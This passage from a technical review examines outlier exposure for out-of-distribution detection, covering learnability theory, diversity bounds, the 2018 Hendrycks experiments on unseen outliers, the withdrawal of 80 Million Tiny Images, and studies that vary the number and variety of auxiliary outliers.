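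Some of the benefit on unseen outliers must therefore come from the features a network learns when it is trained on both tasks at once. The label output of the shared CIFAR-10 network supports this. It was trained with ordinary cross-entropy on ID data, and the outliers affected it only through the shared weights, yet it accepted 29.3% of unseen outliers, compared with 53.0% for an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 67.2% and 67.6%, so the shared features do not always provide this benefit.

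### When detection is learnable at all

In separate theoretical work, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether any algorithm could detect outliers it knows nothing about, using the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner receives labelled ID data and no outliers, and must choose from a fixed class a rule that labels ID inputs and flags everything else. Each problem it might face pairs an ID distribution with an OOD distribution. Detection is learnable for a family of such problems if a single algorithm's error approaches the lowest that any rule in the class could achieve as it receives more data, at a rate that holds for every problem in the family.

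Their main results depend on the family and on the class of rules:

| Family of problems | Learnable? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible pairing | No | The rules differ in how they divide ID from outliers |
| Any family with a pairing that overlaps | No | Some rule makes no errors on the ID data, and some rule makes none on the outliers |
| Every pairing without overlap | No | Some rule flags each input; the class has finite VC dimension; some rule accepts infinitely many inputs |
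| Every pairing without overlap, with neural networks | Only if the number of possible inputs is finite | The network is large enough |
| A finite number of ID distributions | Only if one rule is nearly best on the ID data and on every OOD distribution paired with them | Inputs lie in a bounded region |

Overlap causes trouble because nobody knows how common outliers will be. Suppose an input is equally likely under both distributions. The right decision is to accept it if outliers make up 10% of inputs and to flag it if they make up 90%, but ID training data contain no information about that proportion. Fang and colleagues express this as a necessary condition that a single rule be as good as possible on both ID data and outliers. Formally, for every proportion of outliers, the lowest overall error must equal the weighted average of the lowest errors achievable on each separately.

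The third row is more surprising. VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class of rules can divide in every possible way, and a finite value normally means that ordinary classification is learnable. A finite value is not enough here, because any finite sample leaves gaps between the ID examples, and the learner cannot tell whether new points in a gap would be ID or outliers.

This result does not strictly apply to digital images, because they have a fixed number of pixels with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images is finite. For CIFAR-sized images, that number has about 7,400 digits. A learner that assumes nothing about unseen images might have to see most of the possible ID images before it could safely accept them, so finiteness helps little in practice.

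The result for far-OOD data is more useful. Detection is learnable with a suitable class of rules if some minimum distance separates every ID input from every outlier, and a simple nearest-neighbour detector is enough if the inputs also lie in a closed and bounded region. Fang and colleagues think some near-OOD tasks may involve overlap between ID and outlier data and so may not be learnable, but they leave the question open. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) later extended the theory to the usual evaluation metrics and again proved several impossibility theorems.

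Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found some of this too pessimistic. They relaxed the definition of learnability so that the amount of data a learner needs may differ between ID distributions, with no common limit. They call this non-uniform learnability.

Even so, a lack of overlap does not guarantee that detection is learnable. Their counterexample uses rules that accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. No finite sample of ID data reveals which number is the exception. This class has a VC dimension of just 1 and always contains a perfect rule, so the example also disproves Fang and colleagues' conjecture that detection is learnable under those conditions. If α is the share of outliers at test time, every learning algorithm has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) on some non-overlapping problem, or 25% when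 half the inputs are outliers.

Garov and Chaudhuri get positive results by adding assumptions about the geometry:

- If outliers keep a known minimum distance τ from all ID data, the learner can accept everything within τ of a training example. No outlier can lie there, and the accepted region grows to cover the ID data as examples accumulate.
- If either density is smooth, in the sense that it cannot change faster than a known limit, detection is learnable even when outliers come right up to the ID data. A smooth density has to fade out before it reaches the border, so few of its inputs lie close to it.
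- If the ID data fill a convex region and have a density, the learner can accept the convex hull of the training examples, which is the smallest convex region that contains them.

In the first two cases, but not the convex case, a common limit on the amount of data also exists if the ID data fit within a region of known size. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have some such favourable structure, but they did not test this. The learner must also know the constants in advance, and it is hard to see how anyone would establish τ for "all outliers" in photographs.

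Neither theory includes auxiliary outliers, and Garov and Chaudhuri explicitly set OE aside, but their negative result seems to carry over. An auxiliary set assembled in advance does not depend on which outliers appear later. The learner can infer from it that ID data do not occupy a certain region, but learns nothing new about the rest of the space. Their impossibility proof allows for learners that make their own random draws, and outliers from a fixed distribution are no more informative than such draws outside the region they cover. OE can do better only if the auxiliary outliers are related to the test outliers, or if the network's features happen to exploit some favourable structure in the data.

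### A bound that falls with diversity

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, include auxiliary outliers in their theory and argue that more diverse ones are better. They treat detection as a binary decision and prove an upper limit on the error at test time. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of M training examples,

test error ≤ training error + reducible error + shift error + complexity + √[ln(1/δ)/(2M)] + β

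| Term | Meaning | Measurable without test outliers? |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | Share of ID and auxiliary training data that the detector gets wrong | Yes |
| Reducible error | Disagreement between the detector and an ideal detector for the training mixture, weighted by the gap between training and test densities | No, but zero if training reaches an ideal detector |
| Shift error | Largest disagreement on test data between any detector that is ideal for the training mixture and one that is ideal for the test mixture | No |
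| Complexity | Capacity of the class of detectors to fit random labels (Rademacher complexity) | In principle |
| √[ln(1/δ)/(2M)] | Allowance for an unlucky sample | Yes |
| β | Four times the lowest test error that any detector in the class achieves | No |

The allowance for sampling is small, about 0.004 with 100,000 training examples and δ at 0.05. Yao and colleagues argue that good training removes the reducible error, which leaves the shift error as the main obstacle.

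A variation on the one-dimensional example shows how the shift error works. Suppose the ID data lie between −2 and 2 and the auxiliary outliers between 3 and 5. One detector accepts everything below 2.5, and another accepts only inputs from −2.5 to 2.5. Both classify the training data perfectly. If half the test inputs are outliers at −4, the first detector accepts all of these outliers and the second rejects them. The shift error is based on the worst detector that training could have produced, so it is 0.5. Adding auxiliary outliers between −5 and −3 rules out the first detector and reduces the shift error to zero.

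In Yao and colleagues' diversity theorem, one set of auxiliary outliers is more diverse than another if it contains that set plus groups with new semantic content. A detector that is ideal for the larger set is also ideal for the smaller one, so enlarging the set can only remove candidate detectors. The theorem follows because the worst remaining candidate cannot be worse than the worst candidate before. They illustrate this with points on a plane, where auxiliary outliers from 1,000 classes gave better detection than outliers from ten. They use the same reasoning to justify diverseMix, a method that blends pairs of outliers to make new ones.

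The theorem guarantees only that the limit does not rise. In the example, adding outliers between 6 and 8 also makes the set more diverse by the definition, but the detector that accepts everything below 2.5 still fits the training data, so the shift error stays at 0.5. Even if the limit falls, the actual error may not, because the limit describes the worst detector that fits the training data, which may not be the one that training finds.

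The proof also assumes that all the auxiliary inputs are genuine outliers and that the larger set contains the smaller one. It requires that a single network can be ideal on both the auxiliary outliers and all other outliers, which Yao and colleagues derive from a theorem that ReLU networks of limited width can approximate any detector. The comparison assumes that training goes equally well on both sets and that the complexity term stays the same.

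Somebody assembling an auxiliary set can check the first two, at least in part. Removing images of ID classes is tedious but possible, and one set contains another by construction if it was made by adding to it. But the theorem has no bearing on a choice between two separate collections, such as scenes and textures, when neither contains the other. (The number of classes in each would not settle it.)

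The assumption about networks is harder to accept. The approximation theorem holds for networks of unlimited depth, which can fit arbitrary labels on any finite sample. The complexity term therefore does not shrink as data accumulate, and the limit may be too high to rule anything out. Capping the depth would let the complexity term shrink, but the approximation theorem would no longer apply.

Developers cannot check the terms that matter most, the shift error and β, because both depend on the distribution and proportion of test outliers, which Yao and colleagues treat as unknown. A developer can therefore verify that a new auxiliary set is more diverse in the theorem's sense, but not that it reduced the shift error. Measuring that reduction requires test outliers of kinds kept out of training, and the result applies only to those kinds.

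## The 2018 experiments on unseen outlier types

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure how well classifiers detect types of outlier kept out of training. They tested eight classifiers, five for images and three for text, and compared each one's detection before and after fine-tuning with outlier exposure.

### The design

The image experiments used classifiers trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Places365. For the first three, the auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel images from internet search engines. Those images are too coarse for the Tiny ImageNet and Places365 classifiers, whose outliers came from ImageNet-22K, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes.

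One text classifier sorted newsgroup posts by topic (20 Newsgroups), another sorted questions by type (TREC), and a third sorted film-review sentences into positive and negative (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST). All three used sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as auxiliary outliers.

The two CIFAR classifiers were each tested on eight sets of outliers. Three sets were artificial: Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise (in which every colour value is at one of two extremes) and "blobs", computer-generated shapes with sharp edges. The other five contained real images from Textures, SVHN, Places365, LSUN (scene photographs) and whichever CIFAR dataset the classifier had not been trained on. The text classifiers were tested on ten sets, including image captions, restaurant reviews, e-mails and weblogs.

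To keep training and test outliers apart, Hendrycks and colleagues removed every image that also appears in CIFAR from 80 Million Tiny Images, and removed the ImageNet-1K images from ImageNet-22K. They chose settings such as λ using noise and distorted in-distribution images, so the test outliers did not influence these choices. Each result is an average over ten runs.

### Average results

OE improved the average for every classifier. The last two columns give the percentage of ID data that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of outliers for images and 90% for text.

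| ID data | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, OE | False alarms, ordinary training | False alarms, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 | 34.9 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 | 62.7 | 38.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 | 66.3 | 14.0 |
| Places365 | 66.5 | 90.6 | 63.5 | 28.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 82.7 | 97.7 | 42.4 | 4.9 |
| TREC | 82.1 | 99.3 | 43.5 | 0.8 |
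| SST | 61.6 | 89.3 | 74.9 | 27.3 |

The paper gives the AUROC for SST with OE as 89.3% in the main text but 90.07% in the summary row of the detailed table in the appendix. The ten results above that row average about 89.3%, so the 90.07% is probably a mistake.

False alarm rates are easier to judge as counts. Suppose the CIFAR-10 classifier receives 10,000 images, 100 of them outliers, and the detection threshold is set to catch 95 of those. Before OE, the detector also flags 34.9% of the 9,900 ID images, or about 3,455. After OE, it flags 9.5%, or about 940. The share of flagged images that are outliers rises from about one in 37 to one in 11. Anyone checking the flagged images would have far fewer to look at, but most would still be ID.

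This calculation uses the average over all eight test sets. If every outlier came from CIFAR-100, false alarms would fall from about 4,310 to about 2,770.

### Results by type of outlier

The averages hide much of the variation in the detailed results for the two CIFAR classifiers. Each cell gives the AUROC after ordinary training, followed by the AUROC after OE.

| Test outliers | CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 classifier |
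|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 94.7 → 99.6 | 64.7 → 95.7 |
| Rademacher noise | 79.9 → 99.8 | 79.4 → 93.0 |
| Blobs | 94.5 → 99.8 | 75.3 → 97.2 |
| Textures | 88.4 → 97.7 | 73.8 → 84.8 |
| SVHN | 91.8 → 98.4 | 71.4 → 86.9 |
| Places365 | 87.8 → 96.2 | 74.2 → 86.5 |
| LSUN | 89.1 → 97.6 | 70.7 → 83.4 |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 87.9 → 93.3 | 75.4 → 75.7 |

Excluding the artificial test sets reduces the average improvement from 14.8 points to 10.4 for CIFAR-100, from 24 to about 14 for Places365, and only from 8.5 to 7.6 for CIFAR-10. Noise is also the least clearly unseen test type, because the outliers used to choose the settings included noise. The lower figures are more relevant to a developer who mainly expects photographs of subjects outside the training classes.

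The best evidence that OE generalises to very different outliers comes from the digit classifier. Its auxiliary outliers were ordinary web photographs, but training on them also improved its detection of icons and emojis. At the threshold that catches 95% of these, its false alarm rate fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. For photographs of letters, which look much more like digits than the auxiliary photographs do, the equivalent rate fell from 6.4% to 0.1%. In a preliminary experiment with handwritten digits, Hendrycks and colleagues again used web photographs as auxiliary outliers, and AUPR rose from 94.2% to 97.0%.

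However, digits are an unusually easy case. House numbers look much alike, so a network can reject almost everything else by learning what digits have in common. The ordinary digit classifier already had an AUROC of 98.0%, so outlier exposure was unlikely to fail here.

The CIFAR-100 classifier had far more room to improve, but gained almost nothing at detecting CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC rose by 0.3 points, its false alarm rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%, and its AUPR dropped from 34.3% to 32.6%. Part of the difficulty is that the two datasets have overlapping vehicle classes, which no detector should separate perfectly. The CIFAR-10 classifier gained 5.4 points of AUROC on CIFAR-100. It has only ten classes, and most of CIFAR-100's flowers, fish and furniture resemble none of them.

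The Places365 results show the same weakness. The classifier distinguishes 365 types of scene, and one of the test sets contains scenes of 69 other types. On that set, OE raised the AUROC only from 61.5% to 63.1%, and the false alarm rate stayed at about 87%. The AUROC rose much more on Textures, from 66.6% to 91.4%, and on ImageNet-1K, from 63.0% to 86.5%.

A plausible reason is that ImageNet-22K consists mostly of pictures of objects. Training against it would teach the network to distinguish objects from scenes, which helps with textures and ImageNet photographs but not with a type of scene that the classifier has not seen in training. The same thing happened in the one-dimensional example, where training on outliers around 4 did not help the detector with inputs at −4.

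Outlier exposure can still help when the outliers resemble the ID data. It raised the Tiny ImageNet classifier's AUROC from about 73% to about 98% on 800 ImageNet classes absent from its labels. The auxiliary set in this case contained thousands of other object classes, so the network could learn much more from it about unfamiliar objects. Still, 98% is surprisingly high for photographs from a single collection. A difference in how the ID images and the outliers were resized could have given the network an easy cue, and the experiment does not show whether it relied on that or on image content.

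OE's success on Tiny ImageNet did not extend to full-sized ImageNet either. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, left OE out of their comparison because its inventors had been unable to make it work on ImageNet-1K at 224 × 224 pixels. The 2018 paper does not mention this limit, which matters because many practical classifiers take images of about that size. Shen and colleagues later ran OE on ImageNet-1K, where it still missed most of the outliers.

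### What counts as an outlier in text

OE's text results look strong on all ten test sets. For the film-review classifier, though, two of those sets raise a question about what the detector had learned, because they consist of film reviews from IMDB and restaurant reviews from Yelp. Both kinds of review can be correctly labelled "positive" or "negative", so they are not outliers in the sense of having no correct label.

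OE nevertheless raised the AUROC on the IMDB reviews from about 54% to about 86%. Without OE, the detector was close to chance, which seems reasonable because SST also consists of film reviews. After OE, the detector flagged the IMDB reviews because something in their length, style or vocabulary differed from SST. This counts as a success in the table, but a company that wanted to classify reviews from several websites would consider it a fault.

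The detector was responding to what work on images calls covariate shift. This does not undermine the results for TREC, since a weblog post is not one of its types of question. The SST average, however, therefore mixes rejections that a user would want with others that a user might not.

### Generated outliers, density models and calibration

Lee and colleagues trained their classifier on outliers from a GAN. Hendrycks and colleagues compared this approach with outlier exposure (OE), using the same network architecture for both. They trained with GAN images first and then added OE. The table gives averages over the test sets.

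| ID data | Measure | Ordinary training | With GAN | With GAN and OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1 | 89.6 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | False alarms | 32.3 | 37.3 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2 | 69.3 | 77.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | False alarms | 66.6 | 66.2 | 49.0 |

GAN images raised the AUROC by about two points, but for CIFAR-10 they also increased false alarms at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers. Real outliers helped far more on both measures. The comparison does not show whether this was due to their realism or their variety, because the real images were more realistic than the GAN's and also covered a huge range of subjects, whereas the GAN's objective kept its images close to the ID data. The result is also for a 2017 GAN and may not hold for the much better image generators that came later.

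OE also corrected an error in the density model PixelCNN++, which had rated images of house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 images. With OE, its AUROC was 75.8%, still well below the classifier's 98.4% on the same test.

Bitterwolf and colleagues later reproduced the original failure, measuring 7.1% for a PixelCNN++ on this test and 21.0% for a variational autoencoder, another kind of density model. They also tried likelihood regret, a score based on how much an input's likelihood improves when part of the model adapts to that input alone. With no auxiliary outliers, it achieved 87.4% on house numbers, better than PixelCNN++ with OE, but it failed on another type of outlier, smooth noise, where it achieved only 14.8%.

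The last of these results concerns calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Among predictions that a well-calibrated classifier makes with 60% confidence, 60% are correct. Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration on a mixture of ID data and outliers, counting every prediction on an outlier as wrong. They first rescaled the logits of both the ordinary and the OE classifier, a standard way to improve calibration. With OE, the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 19.4 to 9.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and from 14.7 to 8.2 for CIFAR-100.

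The AUROC results reflect only the order of the scores, but the calibration figures suggest that confidence on unseen outliers fell. The figures do not show that OE makes confidence more accurate on ID data alone, since the outliers in the mixture could account for the whole improvement.

### What the design cannot show

All the test outliers came from public datasets or simple noise recipes that researchers already knew. This is hard to avoid, but it limits what the averages mean. Ten runs reduce the influence of chance on each result, but they don't show how results would vary over other kinds of outlier. The average over eight test sets doesn't estimate performance on the next unfamiliar input either, because nobody drew those sets at random from the inputs a deployed classifier will meet. Replacing the noise with more sets like CIFAR-10 would have lowered the CIFAR-100 average considerably.

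Training and test were also less separate than they first appear. Removing the images that appear in CIFAR did not stop the auxiliary set from containing other photographs of the kinds of things that later served as test outliers, such as dogs, lorries and bedrooms. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich describe a later, smaller version in *outlier exposure*, the page that accompanies their code. They removed images belonging to the classes of CIFAR, Places and LSUN from that version, but had not applied this filter in 2018.

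For those test sets, part of the gain could come from recognising familiar subjects rather than generalising to new ones. The overlap could also have done harm, because an auxiliary set that contains unlabelled cats trains a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about some cats. The published results are not enough to separate the two effects. The objection about familiar subjects does not apply to the emojis or the noise, and mostly does not apply to the textures. OE improved detection on all of them.

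CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are relabelled samples from 80 Million Tiny Images, which also supplied the auxiliary outliers, so the outliers had the same size and origin as the ID images. This helps training because the network cannot tell the two apart by sharpness or compression and has to use the images' content. It also makes the CIFAR results a favourable case. A hospital with its own scanner, for example, would struggle to find millions of unrelated images that look as though they came from the same machine.

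The test of the CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100 benefits most, because the ID data, the auxiliary outliers and the test outliers all come from one source. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) provides a rough check, because its experiments used auxiliary outliers from OpenImages, a separate collection of photographs. Every method separated the two CIFAR datasets less well with these outliers than with 80 Million Tiny Images. OE's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was 91.1%, compared with 93.3% in the 2018 paper. On house numbers, its AUROC was 97.3%, only about a point lower than in the 2018 paper.

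The shared source therefore seems to have contributed a little to the near-OOD result, but the size of the effect is uncertain because training differed between the two papers. Even with the shared source, OE barely helped the CIFAR-100 classifier detect CIFAR-10 images as outliers. Later benchmarks re-tested OE with stricter separation of classes.

### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

Researchers can no longer obtain 80 Million Tiny Images, the main source of auxiliary outliers, from its creators. The creators built it automatically by taking nouns from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and collecting the images that search engines returned for each. Prabhu and Birhane's audit *Large image datasets*, published in June 2020, identified offensive nouns among the categories. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 images had a racist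 slur as their label, and the collection included pornographic pictures taken without consent.

Prabhu and Birhane had urged the removal of the offensive categories, citing a plan to remove 1,593 of the 2,832 categories of people in ImageNet. At the end of June the creators, at MIT and New York University, instead took the whole collection offline, apologised, and asked other researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. Their statement, reprinted by The Next Web (2020), explains that the collection is very large and its images are so small that people can have difficulty recognising what they show, so inspecting them by hand, even if feasible, would not guarantee finding every offensive image. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) treats the case as an example of the limits of big data, because the size that made the dataset attractive also prevents anyone from checking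 it.

OE does not use the labels of its auxiliary outliers, so the slurs never entered the training objective, though the images themselves could have. If nobody could inspect the collection for offensive images, as its creators explained, nobody could inspect it for ID classes such as cats and lorries either. The claim that the auxiliary data contained none had always depended on automatic filters.

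No single dataset became the standard replacement. Hendrycks and colleagues prepared the smaller version mentioned above, with 300,000 images, by removing the overlapping classes and images with what they call divisive metadata. People often use this subset as auxiliary data, according to *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.tinyimages* in PyTorch-OOD, a software library for this research. The subset allows a cleaner test than the original because it excludes classes and not just individual images, but it still shares its source with CIFAR.

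In 2022, Bitterwolf and colleagues found no established substitute for the withdrawn collection and chose OpenImages for their main experiments. They reported results with the withdrawn collection only in an appendix, as *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* had done to allow comparison with earlier work.

Other papers, such as *BackMix* (2025), still take their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. *BackMix* describes the 2018 filter, which removes images that appear in CIFAR-10 but keeps other images of the same classes. Results for "OE on CIFAR-10" from different years can therefore come from training on different auxiliary outliers, and a gap of a point or two between papers may be due to the data rather than the method.

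## Experiments that vary the training outliers

The choice of auxiliary outliers can change the results of outlier exposure by much more than a point or two. Collections of outliers differ in size, variety, how closely they resemble the ID data and which types of outlier they mostly contain. These properties are hard to vary separately. For example, adding ten classes of image to a collection usually adds several thousand images as well.

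### How many outliers

80 Million Tiny Images was far larger than the method needed. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned so briefly that they often used only about 1% of it, or roughly 800,000 images, and they found that a fixed set of 50,000 worked almost as well. Each of those 50,000 images would have been used about 16 times over the same length of training.

*Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2021) and *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) tried much smaller sets of auxiliary outliers on a different task. Each experiment treated one class as normal, such as the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, and used the dataset's other classes as test outliers. The CIFAR-10 experiments took their auxiliary outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, and the experiments on 30 ImageNet classes took theirs from ImageNet-22K. Both excluded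 images or classes that overlapped with the test data.

A single normal class leaves no label probabilities to even out, so the network learns to separate normal images from auxiliary outliers directly. Both papers compared two ways of doing this. A plain binary classifier divides the feature space with a flat boundary, and the normal side can extend indefinitely. The hypersphere classifier, a one-class method, instead requires normal images to lie close to a central point. If φ(x) is the network's feature vector for an image x, then

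p(normal) = exp(−‖φ(x)‖²)

and training applies the usual cross-entropy to this probability. Outliers have to lie far from the centre, in any direction. With no outliers at all, the loss reduces to that of Deep SVDD.

On photographs, the binary classifier did at least as well as the hypersphere classifier, although the hypersphere classifier should generalise better. If all the auxiliary outliers lie on one side of the normal data, nothing in training makes a binary classifier reject points on the other sides, just as the one-dimensional detector accepted −4 after training on outliers around 4. Both papers demonstrate this with points on a plane. The table gives the AUROC on photographs, averaged over the normal classes.

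| Source of the normal class | Best method without outliers | Hypersphere classifier | Binary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | 95.9 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 91.6 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| CUB, 200 kinds of bird | 59.0 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Textures, 47 classes | 56.8 | 72.7 | 73.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | 86.3 | 87.3 | 86.4 |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.4 |

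Surprisingly, the hypersphere classifier's compact boundary brought no advantage, although the binary classifier leads it by less than a point in every row. The gain over methods without outliers is clearest on ImageNet. In the last four rows, the only method without outliers is Deep SVDD, which is a weak comparison.

Details of training can matter more than the choice between these two losses. In 2019, Hendrycks, Mazeika, Kadavath and Song reported an AUROC of 56.1% on the ImageNet test for a binary classifier with the focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that concentrates on hard examples. Ruff and colleagues got 97.5% with the same loss. They could not establish why the results differed, because the earlier code was not public, but they suspect that the earlier experiment used batches with unequal numbers of normal images and outliers.

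Very few outliers were enough to produce most of this effect. Liznerski and colleagues doubled the number of outliers repeatedly, starting from one, and repeated the outliers to fill half of every batch. The hypersphere classifier was better with the smallest sets, but the binary classifier overtook it at eight outliers on CIFAR-10 and at about 32 on ImageNet and CUB. With about 256 random outliers, the binary classifier beat the previous best ImageNet result of 91.6%. Ruff and colleagues had reported that 64 were enough, but they compared against an older best result of 85.7%.

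### Why so few can be enough

Ruff and colleagues suggest that photographs are unusually informative outliers because they contain structure at many scales, so a single photograph can supply unfamiliar textures, edges, shapes and colours. To test this, they trained on 64 ImageNet outliers blurred by increasing amounts, which removes the fine detail first. Detection fell quickly after even slight blurring. It declined similarly on CIFAR-10, but with the hypersphere classifier it did not do so on MNIST, whose simple digits have little structure at different scales.

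The test blurred only the outliers, so the network could separate the training data by sharpness alone, which would not help it detect sharp test outliers. The decline might come from this shortcut rather than from the lost detail.

Liznerski and colleagues avoided the problem in a later experiment by filtering every image, normal or not, in both training and testing. On CIFAR-10, the filter kept only the 16 coarsest of 1,024 frequency components, which reduces a photograph to a few smears of colour. They then searched for the single most useful training outlier. With that outlier, the hypersphere classifier had an AUROC of 77.5%, compared with 77.7% on unfiltered images, and the binary classifier had 68.5%, compared with 69.9%. When the filter removed the coarse structure instead, the hypersphere classifier's AUROC fell to 68.8%. These results suggest that an outlier can be useful without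 fine detail. They do not refute the multiscale explanation, because the experiment used one carefully chosen outlier rather than 64 random ones.

The task probably explains part of the result. A detector trained on strawberries has to reject airliners, grand pianos and volcanoes, and almost any photograph of something else can help it learn to do that. The CUB detectors had to tell one kind of bird from 199 others, and their AUROC was 84.1% even with plenty of outliers.

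### Where more outliers made little difference

Liznerski and colleagues also reversed the roles, treating all but one of the classes as normal and using the remaining one as the test outliers. Both methods then needed more auxiliary outliers to do well, and even with the full set they did somewhat worse than with one normal class. This setup is closer to that of an ordinary classifier, whose ID data cover ten or a hundred classes, so the figure of 256 should not be read as a recommendation for outlier exposure in general.

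Outlier exposure failed more seriously on subtle anomalies. In MVTec-AD, a dataset of manufacturing photographs, intact screws, for example, are normal and damaged screws are anomalies. With all of ImageNet-22K as auxiliary outliers, the hypersphere classifier had an AUROC of about 70% and the binary classifier 66%, while the best specialised method reached about 99%. Changing the number of outliers had almost no effect. A network can separate screws from cats and lorries perfectly by learning what a screw looks like, but a scratched screw still looks like a screw. Several of the strongest methods on this dataset use artificial defects as training outliers. Adding more auxiliary outliers also changed results little on Textures.

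On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the hypersphere classifier did well with any number of outliers, even one, whereas the binary classifier needed many. This matched the older expectation about one-class methods. The images in these datasets are small, greyscale and simple, and methods trained without outliers already handle them fairly well.

### One outlier and none

Liznerski and colleagues also asked how much a single image could help or harm. For each normal class, they started with 64 random candidates and ran 50 rounds of an evolutionary search, which replaced weak candidates with images similar to the successful ones. They judged each candidate by training a network with that image as its only outlier and measuring the network's AUROC on the test set.

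With the best images, the hypersphere classifier averaged 77.7% on CIFAR-10 and 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes, while the binary classifier averaged 69.9% and 75.5%. The abstract presents the 79.3% as decent performance from one well-chosen outlier, but the choice relied on the test outliers, which a real user would not have. With random images, the hypersphere classifier needed about 32 to do as well. The 79.3% is also well below the 91.6% that the best method without outliers achieved on the full set of 30 classes.

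The same search for the worst images gave 43.3% for the hypersphere classifier on CIFAR-10 and 26.3% for the binary classifier on ImageNet, both worse than guessing. At 26.3%, the binary classifier rates a random outlier as more normal than a random normal image in about three out of four pairs.

The experiment with no outliers used CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images with their captions, without any further training. To detect anything that is not a ship, the detector checks whether an image better fits "a photo of a ship" or "a photo of something". The table compares this detector with a version of CLIP fine-tuned on normal images and auxiliary outliers.

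| Source of the normal class | CLIP alone | CLIP with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5 | 99.6 |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 99.88 | 99.90 |
| CUB | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Textures | 90.2 | 94.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.0 | 94.7 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 96.0 |

With pretrained models, outlier exposure made almost no difference on photographs of objects but helped a great deal on handwritten digits, where CLIP alone was not much better than guessing.

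Calling this "zero" outliers is a little misleading, because CLIP's 400 million training images almost certainly include many pictures of the things that served as test outliers, with captions that name them. Liznerski and colleagues acknowledge the issue and note that CLIP's developers removed data that overlapped with their test tasks and found only an insignificant drop in average performance. That eases the concern about copied test images, but CLIP would still have been trained on many other pictures of dogs and lorries. The result is better evidence that broad pretraining can replace a collection of outliers than that a detector can recognise things unlike anything in its training.

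### How varied the outliers are

Hendrycks and colleagues tested variety by exposing a CIFAR-10 classifier to different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. The average AUPR was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes barely improved it. In their main experiment, the ordinary classifier had scored 59.2% and the one exposed to 80 Million Tiny Images 90.5%. (CIFAR-100 was one of the test sets in that experiment, so the comparison is only rough.)

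CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. If they used all of them, going from ten classes to 30 also raised the number of images from 5,000 to 15,000, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of variety. Their test with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in only ten classes, is better evidence. Exposing a CIFAR-100 classifier to those images hardly improved detection over the ordinary classifier, whereas the same number of images from the much more varied web collection had worked almost as well as the full collection.

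Ruff et al. and Liznerski et al. found variety less important. They trained detectors for a single CIFAR-10 class, using outliers from randomly chosen CIFAR-100 classes. Performance rose with the number of outlier classes, but one was enough for a good result. For example, a network trained to distinguish cars from beavers was competitive at detecting images of things other than cars, although the test contained no beavers. Even with one outlier class, the binary classifier did better than the hypersphere classifier.

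The two conclusions may be compatible because the normal data differed. A detector for cars can succeed by learning what cars have in common, and training with beavers as outliers helps somewhat with this. The CIFAR-100 classifier has to treat beavers, buses, roses and 97 other classes as normal. These have very little in common, so it needs to learn the boundaries of each class, and ten kinds of outlier provide little information about most of those boundaries. This explanation fits the finding that more outliers were needed when several classes counted as normal, although neither group varied the number of normal classes and the number of outlier classes together.

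For text, Hendrycks and colleagues replaced one broad collection with another. They used books from Project Gutenberg instead of Wikipedia sentences as the auxiliary outliers for the film-review classifier, and the average AUROC was 90.1% instead of 89.3%. Old novels and encyclopaedia articles differ considerably in style and vocabulary, so the exact source seems to matter little if it is broad enough. (The figure also matches the stray 90.07% in the paper's appendix, which may therefore come from the Gutenberg run.)

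### How close the outliers are to the ID data

Adding noise to ID images is an easy way to obtain outliers that resemble the ID data. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this and found that the classifier soon memorised the noise pattern and detected new types of outlier no better than before. The noisy images were close to the ID data in content, but the network could recognise them all by one superficial feature, so it could reach a low loss without learning anything else about them.

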